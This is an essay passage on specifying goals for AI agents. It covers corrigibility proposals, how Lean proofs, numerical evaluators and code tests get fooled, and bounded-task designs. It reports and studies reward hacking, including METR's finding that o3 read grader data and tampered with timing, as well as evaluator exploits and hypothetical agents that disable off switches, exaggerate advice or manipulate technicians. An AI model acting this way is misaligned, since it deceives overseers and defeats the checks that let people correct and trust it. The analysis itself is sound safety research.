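Waiting is better because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. But if the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10, waiting can't improve on acting. If there is also a 1% chance that the person presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9. According to the summary of this result in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the agent keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about its utility. An agent whose goal is a full cauldron has no such uncertainty.

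This argument is sound for a maximiser, but a threshold weakens it. Suppose the broomstick fills the cauldron with 99% probability if nobody interrupts it, and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. If s is the chance that someone switches it off first, the ordinary plan is acceptable as long as

0.99 × (1 − s) ≥ 0.95

which holds for any s up to about 4%. Below that, the broomstick has no need to disable the switch, though it has no reason to protect it either. Above that, the ordinary plan fails the test, and disabling the switch may be the easiest way to pass. Designers might be tempted to redefine success as "the cauldron is full or someone has pressed the switch", but then the broomstick could succeed by frightening someone into pressing it.

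*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes to make corrigibility, or being easy to correct, the goal itself. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its "principals", to guide, correct and control it. If a principal asked for coffee, the AI would check what kind they wanted and that the cup wouldn't burn them, then bring it, and it would stop at once if told to. It would fill a cauldron only because it was following an instruction.

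Harms compares corrigibility with maximising diamond. The diamond goal is simpler and more physical, so designers should find it easier to get roughly right at the start. But an agent with a roughly right diamond goal would defend that goal against its makers, whereas a roughly corrigible agent should help them find and fix its flaws. Harms thinks that designers who could contain every failed attempt with certainty would eventually build a true diamond maximiser, because they could keep trying. He hopes corrigibility would let them keep trying without perfect containment. He opposes adding other top-level goals, even good ones, because an AI trained to be both corrigible and ethical might protect a crude version of ethics from correction.

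However, correctability is far from a simple physical fact, because it concerns the relationship between an agent and certain people over time. A description of the final state of the world doesn't show whether the agent maintained that relationship. Being correctable also takes judgement. In one of Harms's examples, a captain tells a spaceship's AI to deactivate while it has the life-support system in pieces. An AI that simply stopped could kill the crew, so a corrigible one would mention the problem and offer to reassemble the system first. Harms accepts that a corrigible AI would build a biological weapon for a principal who still insisted after repeated warnings.

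Nobody has yet made the idea precise. Harms had proposed a mathematical measure of how much power an AI gives people, and in November 2025 he reported that it fails catastrophically. In simplified form it is

power = average of [ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, and f(x, y) is the world the AI brings about when a person holds values x and their actions express values y. The first term rewards the AI for satisfying whatever values the actions express. The second subtracts a baseline in which people's actions match their real values, so the AI also gains by making the baseline worlds terrible. Since people's actions usually do match their values, the best policy is to ruin the actual world and obey people only in imaginary cases where they act against their own values.

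Harms still favours corrigibility as a target, but he now thinks it would be harder to reach by trial and error. Small changes to a network needn't produce small changes in how corrigible it is, and tests may stop revealing flaws long before the flaws are gone. Yudkowsky objects more fundamentally that learning to be competent teaches an agent to resist interference, so training for corrigibility works against everything else it learns. Harms knew of no published experiment that demonstrates this. Essentially no empirical work had tested his own proposal either, according to an interview with him recorded in October 2025.

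A more modest solution is to give the machine bounded tasks, which reduce the need for correction. If the owner gives the broomstick the wrong goal, the mistake lasts only until 1 pm, and he can phrase the next day's request differently. One reviewer of Harms's proposal notes that the researcher Eric Drexler favours AIs with very bounded goals, and the reviewer thinks such goals seem to produce corrigibility as a side effect. The reviewer cites software written by teams of Claude models, each doing a fairly simple job, as a hint that the world may be moving that way. Arbital similarly suggests that a task-directed machine with known algorithms might be "corrigible-by-default" while its programmers work out how it represents things. This approach relies on the machine really stopping at the end of its task, and on no single task being able to do irreparable damage, which is harder to ensure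 in a laboratory that handles viruses than when carrying a bucket of water.

### Instructions to language models

People now give most AI agents their goals in ordinary language. When someone tells a language-model agent to put the strawberry on the plate, the agent pursues that object-level goal as part of a wider disposition to do what the user means. If the plate is broken, it will probably look for another one or ask. An agent with only the strawberry goal would have no reason to do either, and could leave the strawberry on the shards. The wider disposition is indirect, and it supplies the conditions that the user didn't think to mention. The outcome depends on how well the model understands what the user means, and on whether it is really trying to do it.

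Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that models like GPT-4 have made goals much easier to state. He distinguishes between a model understanding human values, giving people an explicit judgement of any outcome they describe, and caring about those values. Understanding alone might be of no use to us, since the model could lie or stay silent. Barnett accepts that researchers at MIRI never expected machines to lack understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that they also expected the explicit judgement to be hard to get, and that GPT-4 came close to supplying it at the level of an ordinary person.

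Part of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, where Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the flood a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

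The usual reply is that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. Soares thinks that choosing something worth optimising for is less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. He also denies that GPT-4 has solved the smaller part. He considers the hard part of it to be finding concepts that are still good once a superintelligence optimises for them, rather than knowing to call 911 when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doesn't think ordinary people can supply those concepts directly either.

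Soares's point matters a great deal for an AI that will push its goal to the limit, but less for one with a bounded task. To fill a cauldron safely, a machine needs to recognise that a flooded workshop is a bad result, which takes only everyday judgement. When it comes to stating goals, Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for simple, bounded ones.

Barnett points out that models carry out what people intend as well as describing it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, he allows that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised in the natural way. A critic answered that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from AIs too weak to seize power. Such an AI might sincerely help people until it became capable enough to notice a better way to achieve its goals.

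Barnett replied that models would become much more agentic within a few years and stay about as easy to correct. They have become more agentic, but it is harder to judge whether they are still as easy to correct, because both sides expect good behaviour on ordinary tasks. The critic suspected that the two sides' predictions wouldn't differ until it was too late to act on the answer.

### Formal goals that are still about people

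Orthogonal, a small research organisation, proposes a goal written entirely in mathematics, without words, and an AI designed from the start to take such a goal as its input. Its researchers distrust goals that point to something inside the AI's changing model of the world, and want a goal that stays good however much the AI improves itself. They judge a formula by whether an imaginary oracle with unlimited computing power would act well if given it. A real AI would then only have to approximate the oracle well enough.

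Orthogonal's best candidate, QACI (short for "question-answer counterfactual interval"), sounds like the diamond formula but has very different content. Someone receives a question stored as data and, after a fixed interval, stores an answer. The mathematics defines what they would have answered if the question had been different, and the AI's goal comes from answers to questions about what it should do. Human judgement therefore determines everything the AI will pursue, even though no step relies on how the AI interprets a human word.

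QACI is therefore both formal and indirect, like Christiano's 2012 proposal. Its formula must pick out one person and one piece of data in a mathematical description of the universe, which is another form of the problem of locating people. Orthogonal expects that most possible futures would still go badly, and that its plan might save fewer than one in ten.

### The cost of many objectives

If a goal has to contain human judgement, designers can still ask how much. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats this as a problem of communication. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for every objective differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, however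 cleverly they communicate, the number of bits they need grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list.

A goal with only one objective can still be expensive, because it may depend on many details of the world. Let D be the number of states an objective has to tell apart, and ν the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. For a broad class of methods in which no message changes beliefs too abruptly, the bound becomes

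M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Agents with limited computing power, which learn about one another by drawing samples, can do far worse. Nayebi constructs a case with one task and two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, as they might over a very rare event. The agents then need on the order of e^D samples before they exchange their first message. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 samples for 10 states and ten trillion for 30. Nayebi chose the case to be as bad as possible, and many practical goals involve nothing so rare. But it shows that agents can need a great many samples to agree even when they have few objectives.

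Simple physical goals keep both the number of objectives and the number of states, D, small. The cauldron goal has one objective and only a handful of states to distinguish, such as too low, full and overflowing. An objective that depended on every detail of the kitchen would have an astronomical D. But the cauldron goal's D is small because it ignores the rest of the kitchen, and the bounds don't count any damage the agent does there. For large state spaces, Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on the states where a mistake would be dangerous, since nobody can check every state.

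In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes making an agent correctable by giving it five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Nayebi proves that an agent that follows this order will be corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, and that no single unconstrained reward can guarantee the same. Unlike in Harms's proposal, the task remains a goal in its own right, though with the lowest priority, and it could easily be a simple one such as filling a cauldron or copying a strawberry.

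One commenter doubted that strict priorities would work in an agent that maximises expected values. The agent can nearly always find some plan that makes deference a trillionth more likely, so it might never get to the task. Nayebi replied that the safety objectives test only the next step, and that the agent can pass the deference test by waiting for approval. The commenter agreed that this works in theory, but thought it would be hard to make a real AI so short-sighted about its safety objectives.

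## How machine-checked goals have held up in practice

Engineers already give AI systems many goals that a program can check, such as a theorem to prove, a number to raise or a test to pass. The program, called a verifier, only measures success, so its verdict can differ from the target fact. Proof checkers come closest to testing the target fact. Numerical search scores, code tests and laboratory instruments are less dependable, roughly in that order.

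Even a rare flaw in a verifier can matter. Suppose a system tries candidate solutions at random until the verifier accepts one. If a fraction g of the candidates really solve the problem and a fraction x only fool the verifier, then

P(genuine | accepted) = g / (g + x)

Suppose one candidate answer in a million exploits a flaw in the verifier. If one in a hundred solves the problem, 99.99% of accepted answers are genuine. If only one in a billion solves it, about one accepted answer in a thousand is genuine. So verifiers need to be most reliable on hard problems, which are the ones people most want help with. AI systems don't search at random, and if one looks for flaws, even fewer of its accepted answers will be genuine.

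### A theorem as a goal

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the result step by step. "Prove this statement" is therefore an object-level goal about symbols. It has a more natural end than filling a cauldron, where the broomstick can always doubt its camera. Anyone can rerun a proof check on another computer, and a second valid proof doesn't make the theorem any truer.

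In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(δn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer steps than that for every δ above zero, once n is large enough.

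OpenAI's model found its proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The difference doesn't affect the refutation. For example, a running time of 2^(n / log n) would refute the hypothesis, and so would the slower 2^(n / log log n). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

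Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, was still a little disappointed. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking. A goal of producing a valid proof doesn't require the prover to be human or to explain its thinking.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, was a much larger test. The human proof is 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that decades of human reading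 had missed.

The classification of finite simple groups takes far less space to state than to prove. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) stated it in a few lines of Lean years before anyone had a Lean proof. But those lines depend on definitions of every kind of group on the list, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. If an error in a definition leaves a group off the list, the theorem is false and no agent can prove it, so somebody will probably notice. A definition could also be so broad that it covers every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial, and Lean would accept a proof that didn't classify the groups at all.

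Van Doorn's file also included an axiom called "omitted", which proves any statement. He used it legitimately, to state theorems without their proofs. But a verifier that tested only whether a file compiles would accept this axiom as a proof of the classification.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions in November 2026 for anyone faced with a "Lean-verified" proof, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* summarises:

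1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the file compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, far too many for anyone to read. The statement it proves fits on one line. Alpöge used the definition already in Lean's mathematical library, so he couldn't have changed it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and a tool called comparator confirmed that it proves the one-line statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

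People can therefore check a goal of this kind without understanding how the machine achieved it. This saves less work when there are several theorems, but still a lot. For ten results OpenAI published together, a reader needs to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out.

### Proving the wrong statement

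Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In logic, "everything with property P has property Q" is true if nothing has property P. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is therefore a theorem, because no such primes exist, and an AI asked to prove it would succeed at once.

In January 2026, Lean users discussed a formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Tomas Skrivan observes that the definition of a smooth solution contains an equation that can never hold, so one could prove anything by assuming that such a solution exists. The definition also allowed the region containing the fluid to be empty. Skrivan was reading on his phone, so these errors were not subtle for an expert, but the compiler does not check for errors of this kind.

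Definitions also depend on one another, so a mistake in one can spread. Axiom Math's agents translated about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told the reporter Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the definitions mustn't "fight with each other". Using a definition in many theorems offers some protection, because a bad one will often make an expected result unprovable, but a definition written for a single goal isn't tested this way.

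Experts can also disagree about what the right statement is. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, although they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem provides only "weak existence", which the official text of the prize problem rules out. Weak existence means that a series of approximations has some limit, whose properties may be unknown. Woit's objection applies even if the proof contains no mistakes, because "the theory exists" can be a stronger or a weaker claim,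 and mathematicians have to decide which one they want proved.

A different mismatch arises when people treat a Lean check as a check on a written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model was asked to write that argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the file, but the original argument was still wrong.

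Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code that OpenAI published for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and verify the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code uses a different bound and a different method to reach it.

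The likely cause is that the AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in that process compares the proof with the paper. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. Readers can therefore rely on the check for the truth of the theorem, but not for the lemmas in the paper.

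Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate all mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one line of Lean and deciding whether it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

### Fooling the proof checker

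Violeta Hernández, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), distinguishes stating the wrong theorem from making Lean accept a false one. The second is much rarer, but it happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any other statement follows, and the developers posted a fix an hour after his report. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account.

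Using several checkers helps because different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the release notes in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) explain how someone could get around this too. The bug also worked when people used comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share it, but nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that one file could exploit both. If two independent checkers each miss one accidental error in a million, both will miss the same error only once in a trillion, but that calculation doesn't apply to a file written by someone who has studied both programs in order to defeat them.

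Another fault came to light in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a few lines of nonsense. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security firm had found an error in a function that extracts pieces of text. The error was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

In both cases, people were testing or reviewing the software. Nobody has found a sign of such a trick in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which every available kernel accepted. But an agent whose only goal was Lean's acceptance could use such bugs, and on an unsolved problem such as Collatz, finding a bug may well be easier than finding a proof.

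### Scores for numerical searches

Many mathematical goals involve finding the best object of some kind instead of a proof. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such objects by having a language model repeatedly rewrite programs while an evaluator scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

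AlphaEvolve succeeded with kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve improved the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. The evaluator added a penalty for each pair of spheres that overlapped, so a perfect arrangement would score zero. Because computers round numbers, the search reached a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ rather than exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues then proved that an exact arrangement must exist close to the one the search had found.

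Other searches went wrong in what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. It happened on the first problem they attempted. Take a function f, slide a copy of it sideways by a distance t, and measure how much the two overlap:

A(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

The aim is to keep the overlap large for every shift from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the function's total area:

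score = (smallest A(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians already had a function that scores about 0.37 and a proof that none can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically, using a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a wildly irregular function with an estimated score above the proven limit.

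To see how this can happen, suppose an evaluator computes the overlap correctly, but only at the shifts 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Compare a flat block, 2 units wide and 1 high, with a comb of 2,000 spikes, each 0.0001 wide and 1 high, spaced 0.001 apart.

| Function | Area | Smallest overlap at the shifts checked | Score given | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat block | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
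| Comb | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |

The copy's spikes land exactly on spikes of the original at every shift the evaluator checks. At a shift of 0.0005, which it doesn't check, they all fall into gaps and the overlap is zero.

If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. That would completely repair the made-up evaluator, provided the steps were as wide as the spacing h between the shifts. The overlap then changes in a straight line from one checked shift to the next:

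A((k + s)h) = (1 − s) × A(kh) + s × A((k + 1)h), for s between 0 and 1

The smallest overlap must therefore occur at a shift that the evaluator checks. The designers kept the same evaluator but restricted the candidates to ones it can score correctly. They might miss a slightly better function that isn't made of steps, but that seems a minor loss.

The cheating was easy to spot here because there was a proven limit of 0.411. Without a known limit, a function that exploited the evaluator only slightly might have passed for a discovery. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes later work with AlphaEvolve, gives the mathematician the job of designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

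A search can also pass every test without exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, yet not show that its result holds in untested cases. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction of sets containing a line in every direction that would work for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only some of those primes. For three dimensions, one AI system derived a general proof and another formalized it in Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for this process, so people checked them by hand.

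### Code and its tests

Tests for code usually run a program on a limited number of inputs, often on the same machine as the program that grades it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that rewrites GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The goal was to produce the same output in less time, and Sakana reported that many operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up was actually about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the check for correct output.

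The goal, "the same output in less time", was clear enough and close to a purely physical condition. The test was flawed, and the search found the flaw before the company did. Outside users caught that kernel, and a stricter test could have caught it too.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how often models exploit the way they are scored. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks (about 30%), and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (0.7%). In one attempt, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead searched the grader's working data for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timing.

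Part of the gap between 30% and 0.7% is probably due to opportunity, since the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Such rates are therefore weak evidence about a model's goals. A model with a low rate may aim to do the task properly, or it may not have found a way to cheat. The high rate doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because o3 consistently answered no when METR asked whether this behaviour matched what users intended. o3 is now an old model, but METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a large evaluation had been preoccupied with finding out how it was scored.

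### Laboratory measurements

In physical science, the goal concerns a fact outside the computer, so somebody has to measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models had designed proteins to bind to five targets, with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests can measure whether a protein binds to its target. About 11% of the designs did, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

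A low success rate is mildly reassuring about the verifier, since it rejected most of what the models proposed. Binding tests can still give false positives, because some proteins stick to almost anything, including the surface of the instrument. Careful laboratories therefore also test each design against molecules it shouldn't bind. A protein that binds is still far from being a useful drug, but that is a limit of the goal, not of the measurement.

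The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had more trouble. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The software counted an attempt as a success when it estimated that more than half of the sample was the target.

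In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials. Their main criticism was that the automated analysis didn't reliably distinguish predicted compounds from known materials with the same ingredients. In many of the predicted compounds, two metals occupy separate positions in the crystal, while in the known material they may be mixed at random over those positions. The X-ray patterns of the two can differ only by some weak extra peaks. This problem affected about two-thirds of the reported successes. A later correction to the original A-Lab paper reduced the number of successes to 36 of 57 targets and changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title.

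The X-ray instrument had worked properly, but the program that interpreted its readings made an error, which specialists found by looking at the same patterns. The word "novel" caused a separate problem, because whether a compound is new depends on what chemists have made before, which no measurement of the powder can establish. A narrower goal, such as making a gram of a specific compound with specific metals in specific positions, would have avoided the problem of novelty but not the program's error.

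An older experiment shows that a system can score well on an accurate measurement without doing what its builders intended. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, used an evolutionary program to connect transistors on a circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, so the program kept the designs whose output was closest to such a signal. Some of the winning circuits were radio receivers that generated no signal of their own. They used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

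The instrument correctly measured an oscillating output. But Bird and Layzell wanted the circuit to be the source of the signal, and their score didn't depend on that. Testing each circuit inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves would have shown whether it was the source.

Those transistors had no intent to deceive. The evolutionary program kept whatever scored well, yet the result closely resembles Sakana's fast, useless kernel. An exploited test is therefore good evidence of a gap in the specification, but weak evidence that the system has a goal of its own. A success is just as hard to interpret, because an agent whose only goal is to get Lean to accept the file could submit the same valid proof as one whose goal is to prove the theorem.

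To tell these agents apart, researchers would have to give them an easier way to get the file accepted, such as a checker with a known bug, and see which of them used it. Even then, a capable agent might submit an honest proof because it suspected a test.

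## Using such goals for hard engineering and science

A goal can be physical, checkable and limited and still require a discovery. Suppose a materials laboratory gives an AI agent this request: "Make one gram of a crystal that superconducts at −50 °C and ordinary pressure, in this laboratory, within 30 days." A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. If nobody knows which crystal would do so under these conditions, the agent has to do research to find one. The main dispute about using simple goals for valuable work is whether an agent that is good enough at research would stay within the limits of such a request.

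### One gram in thirty days

| Clause | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "one gram" | Extra crystal earns nothing | How sure the agent must be that it has a gram |
| "of a crystal" | X-rays can show whether the atoms form a regular lattice | Whether a powder or a mixture counts |
| "superconducts at −50 °C and ordinary pressure" | Instruments can test it, and nobody has to name the compound | Mistaken or faked readings, and poisonous compounds |
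| "in this laboratory" | Where the agent must make the crystal | What it may order in, send out or ask people to do |
| "within 30 days" | When further work stops counting | What the agent leaves running afterwards |

The clause about superconductivity needs the most repair, although it looks exact. The usual test is to pass a current through the sample and check that the voltage is zero. A short circuit between the contacts also gives a reading of zero. So does a gram of ordinary material with one continuous superconducting thread in it, because the current follows the thread. Superconductors also expel magnetic fields, and the strength of that effect can be used to estimate how much of the sample superconducts. The operators should require both tests and have a second laboratory repeat them on instruments that the agent can't reach.

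Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that engineers normally limit a task by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. The crystal request states a purpose and part of a scope. The operators would have to add a budget (say, 150 furnace runs), a list of gases that must not escape, a rule that the agent may act only through the laboratory's own equipment, and a minimum probability of success.

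The work might then go like this. The agent reads the literature and proposes 400 compounds. The operators strike out those containing thallium, which is very poisonous. The agent plans five furnace runs a day and revises its list after each failure. On day 22 a sample passes both tests, and a technician takes half of it to the second laboratory. On day 30 the operators switch off the agent's computers and check that the furnaces are cold. People used their judgement at several points, but the agent never needed a theory of human welfare.

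Task-directed AI limits what the agent is meant to achieve. An agent with such a goal could still be very good at talking a technician into breaking a rule, so several proposals limit more than the goal.

### Keeping the system ignorant of people

Arbital describes a "behaviourist" AI that understands materials and machines but can model human minds only in some restricted way. The name refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. The restriction is meant to stop the AI from manipulating its users and from modelling a person in such detail that the model is itself sentient.

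*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model on scientific and technical problems inside a sandbox, and inspect its internals to make sure it isn't thinking about anything outside. Hubinger thinks such a model would be much less able to trick people. But he expects that the best possible STEM AIs would have subgoals that put them at odds with humanity, so safety depends on keeping such subgoals from forming. A model that thinks only about its sandbox could also build another model that thinks about the world outside.

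Ignorance of people also makes side effects harder to avoid. If the crystal agent knows nothing about human bodies, it has no reason to treat a leak of poisonous gas as worse than a leak of argon, so the operators must foresee every hazard themselves. Drexler would instead train models on material such as news, fiction and court records to predict what people approve of, and use them to flag side effects that people would consider important. A laboratory could perhaps combine the two approaches, with a planner that knows only chemistry and a reviewer that knows about people but can't operate the furnaces.

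Hubinger also worries that a successful STEM AI might produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. STEM AI can't think about people, so it can't help with research on aligning AI with them. Developers have mostly built general-purpose models instead, including the GPT-6 models that designed binding proteins.

### Limiting jobs and skills

Drexler would divide the work into services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. For the crystal, one service could suggest compounds, another could predict which are stable, a third could plan the furnace runs, and a fourth could check the measurements for errors. None of them needs the finished crystal as its goal.

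Drexler also proposes a change in how engineers train systems that give advice. If ignored advice is worth nothing, an adviser that aims at results picks the advice a that maximises

P(followed | a) × E[value | a is followed]

and it can raise the first factor by exaggerating. Drexler would rate advice by the second factor alone. Suppose an honest description of one recipe persuades the chemists 40% of the time, and the recipe works in 50% of the cases in which they try it. An exaggerated description of a worse recipe persuades them 90% of the time, but that recipe works in only 30% of cases. Aiming at results favours the exaggeration, by 0.27 to 0.20, whereas Drexler's rule favours the better recipe, by 0.5 to 0.3. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is seductive.

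Bagiński and Bullock (2025), in *Bounded AI might be viable*, want to limit both a system's capabilities and the domain it affects. They hope for a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are capable enough in some respects to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Where they are unsure of those limits, they want people to be able to interrupt the system in time.

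One proposed example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small laboratory-grown versions of organs. The assistant has to understand the literature, turn it into a search over molecules, and design and fix experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A trusted person or a conventional program checks every experiment before it runs. The search stays close to drugs that people have already tested, and promising candidates still go through full trials on animals and people.

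Like quantilizing, staying close to known drugs makes unusual solutions harder to find. It works well if good drugs resemble existing ones, but a superconductor that works at −50 °C may look nothing like the compounds chemists have tried.

It is also unclear whether designers can separate the capabilities they want from the ones they don't. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes, so nobody can set the two to different levels of ability. Yudkowsky similarly writes in his list on MIRI's website that any method for driving red cars will also drive blue ones. A drug assistant that can write software for laboratory robots already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself.

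Bagiński and Bullock relied partly on how uneven language models' abilities were in early 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. General models have since become strong in far more fields, so that unevenness no longer offers much protection. Their other suggestion, to limit the whole system and not just the model, remains more useful. Designers can withhold network access even from a model that knows how to use it. As they acknowledge, though, such restrictions hold only if the model is too weak to get around them.

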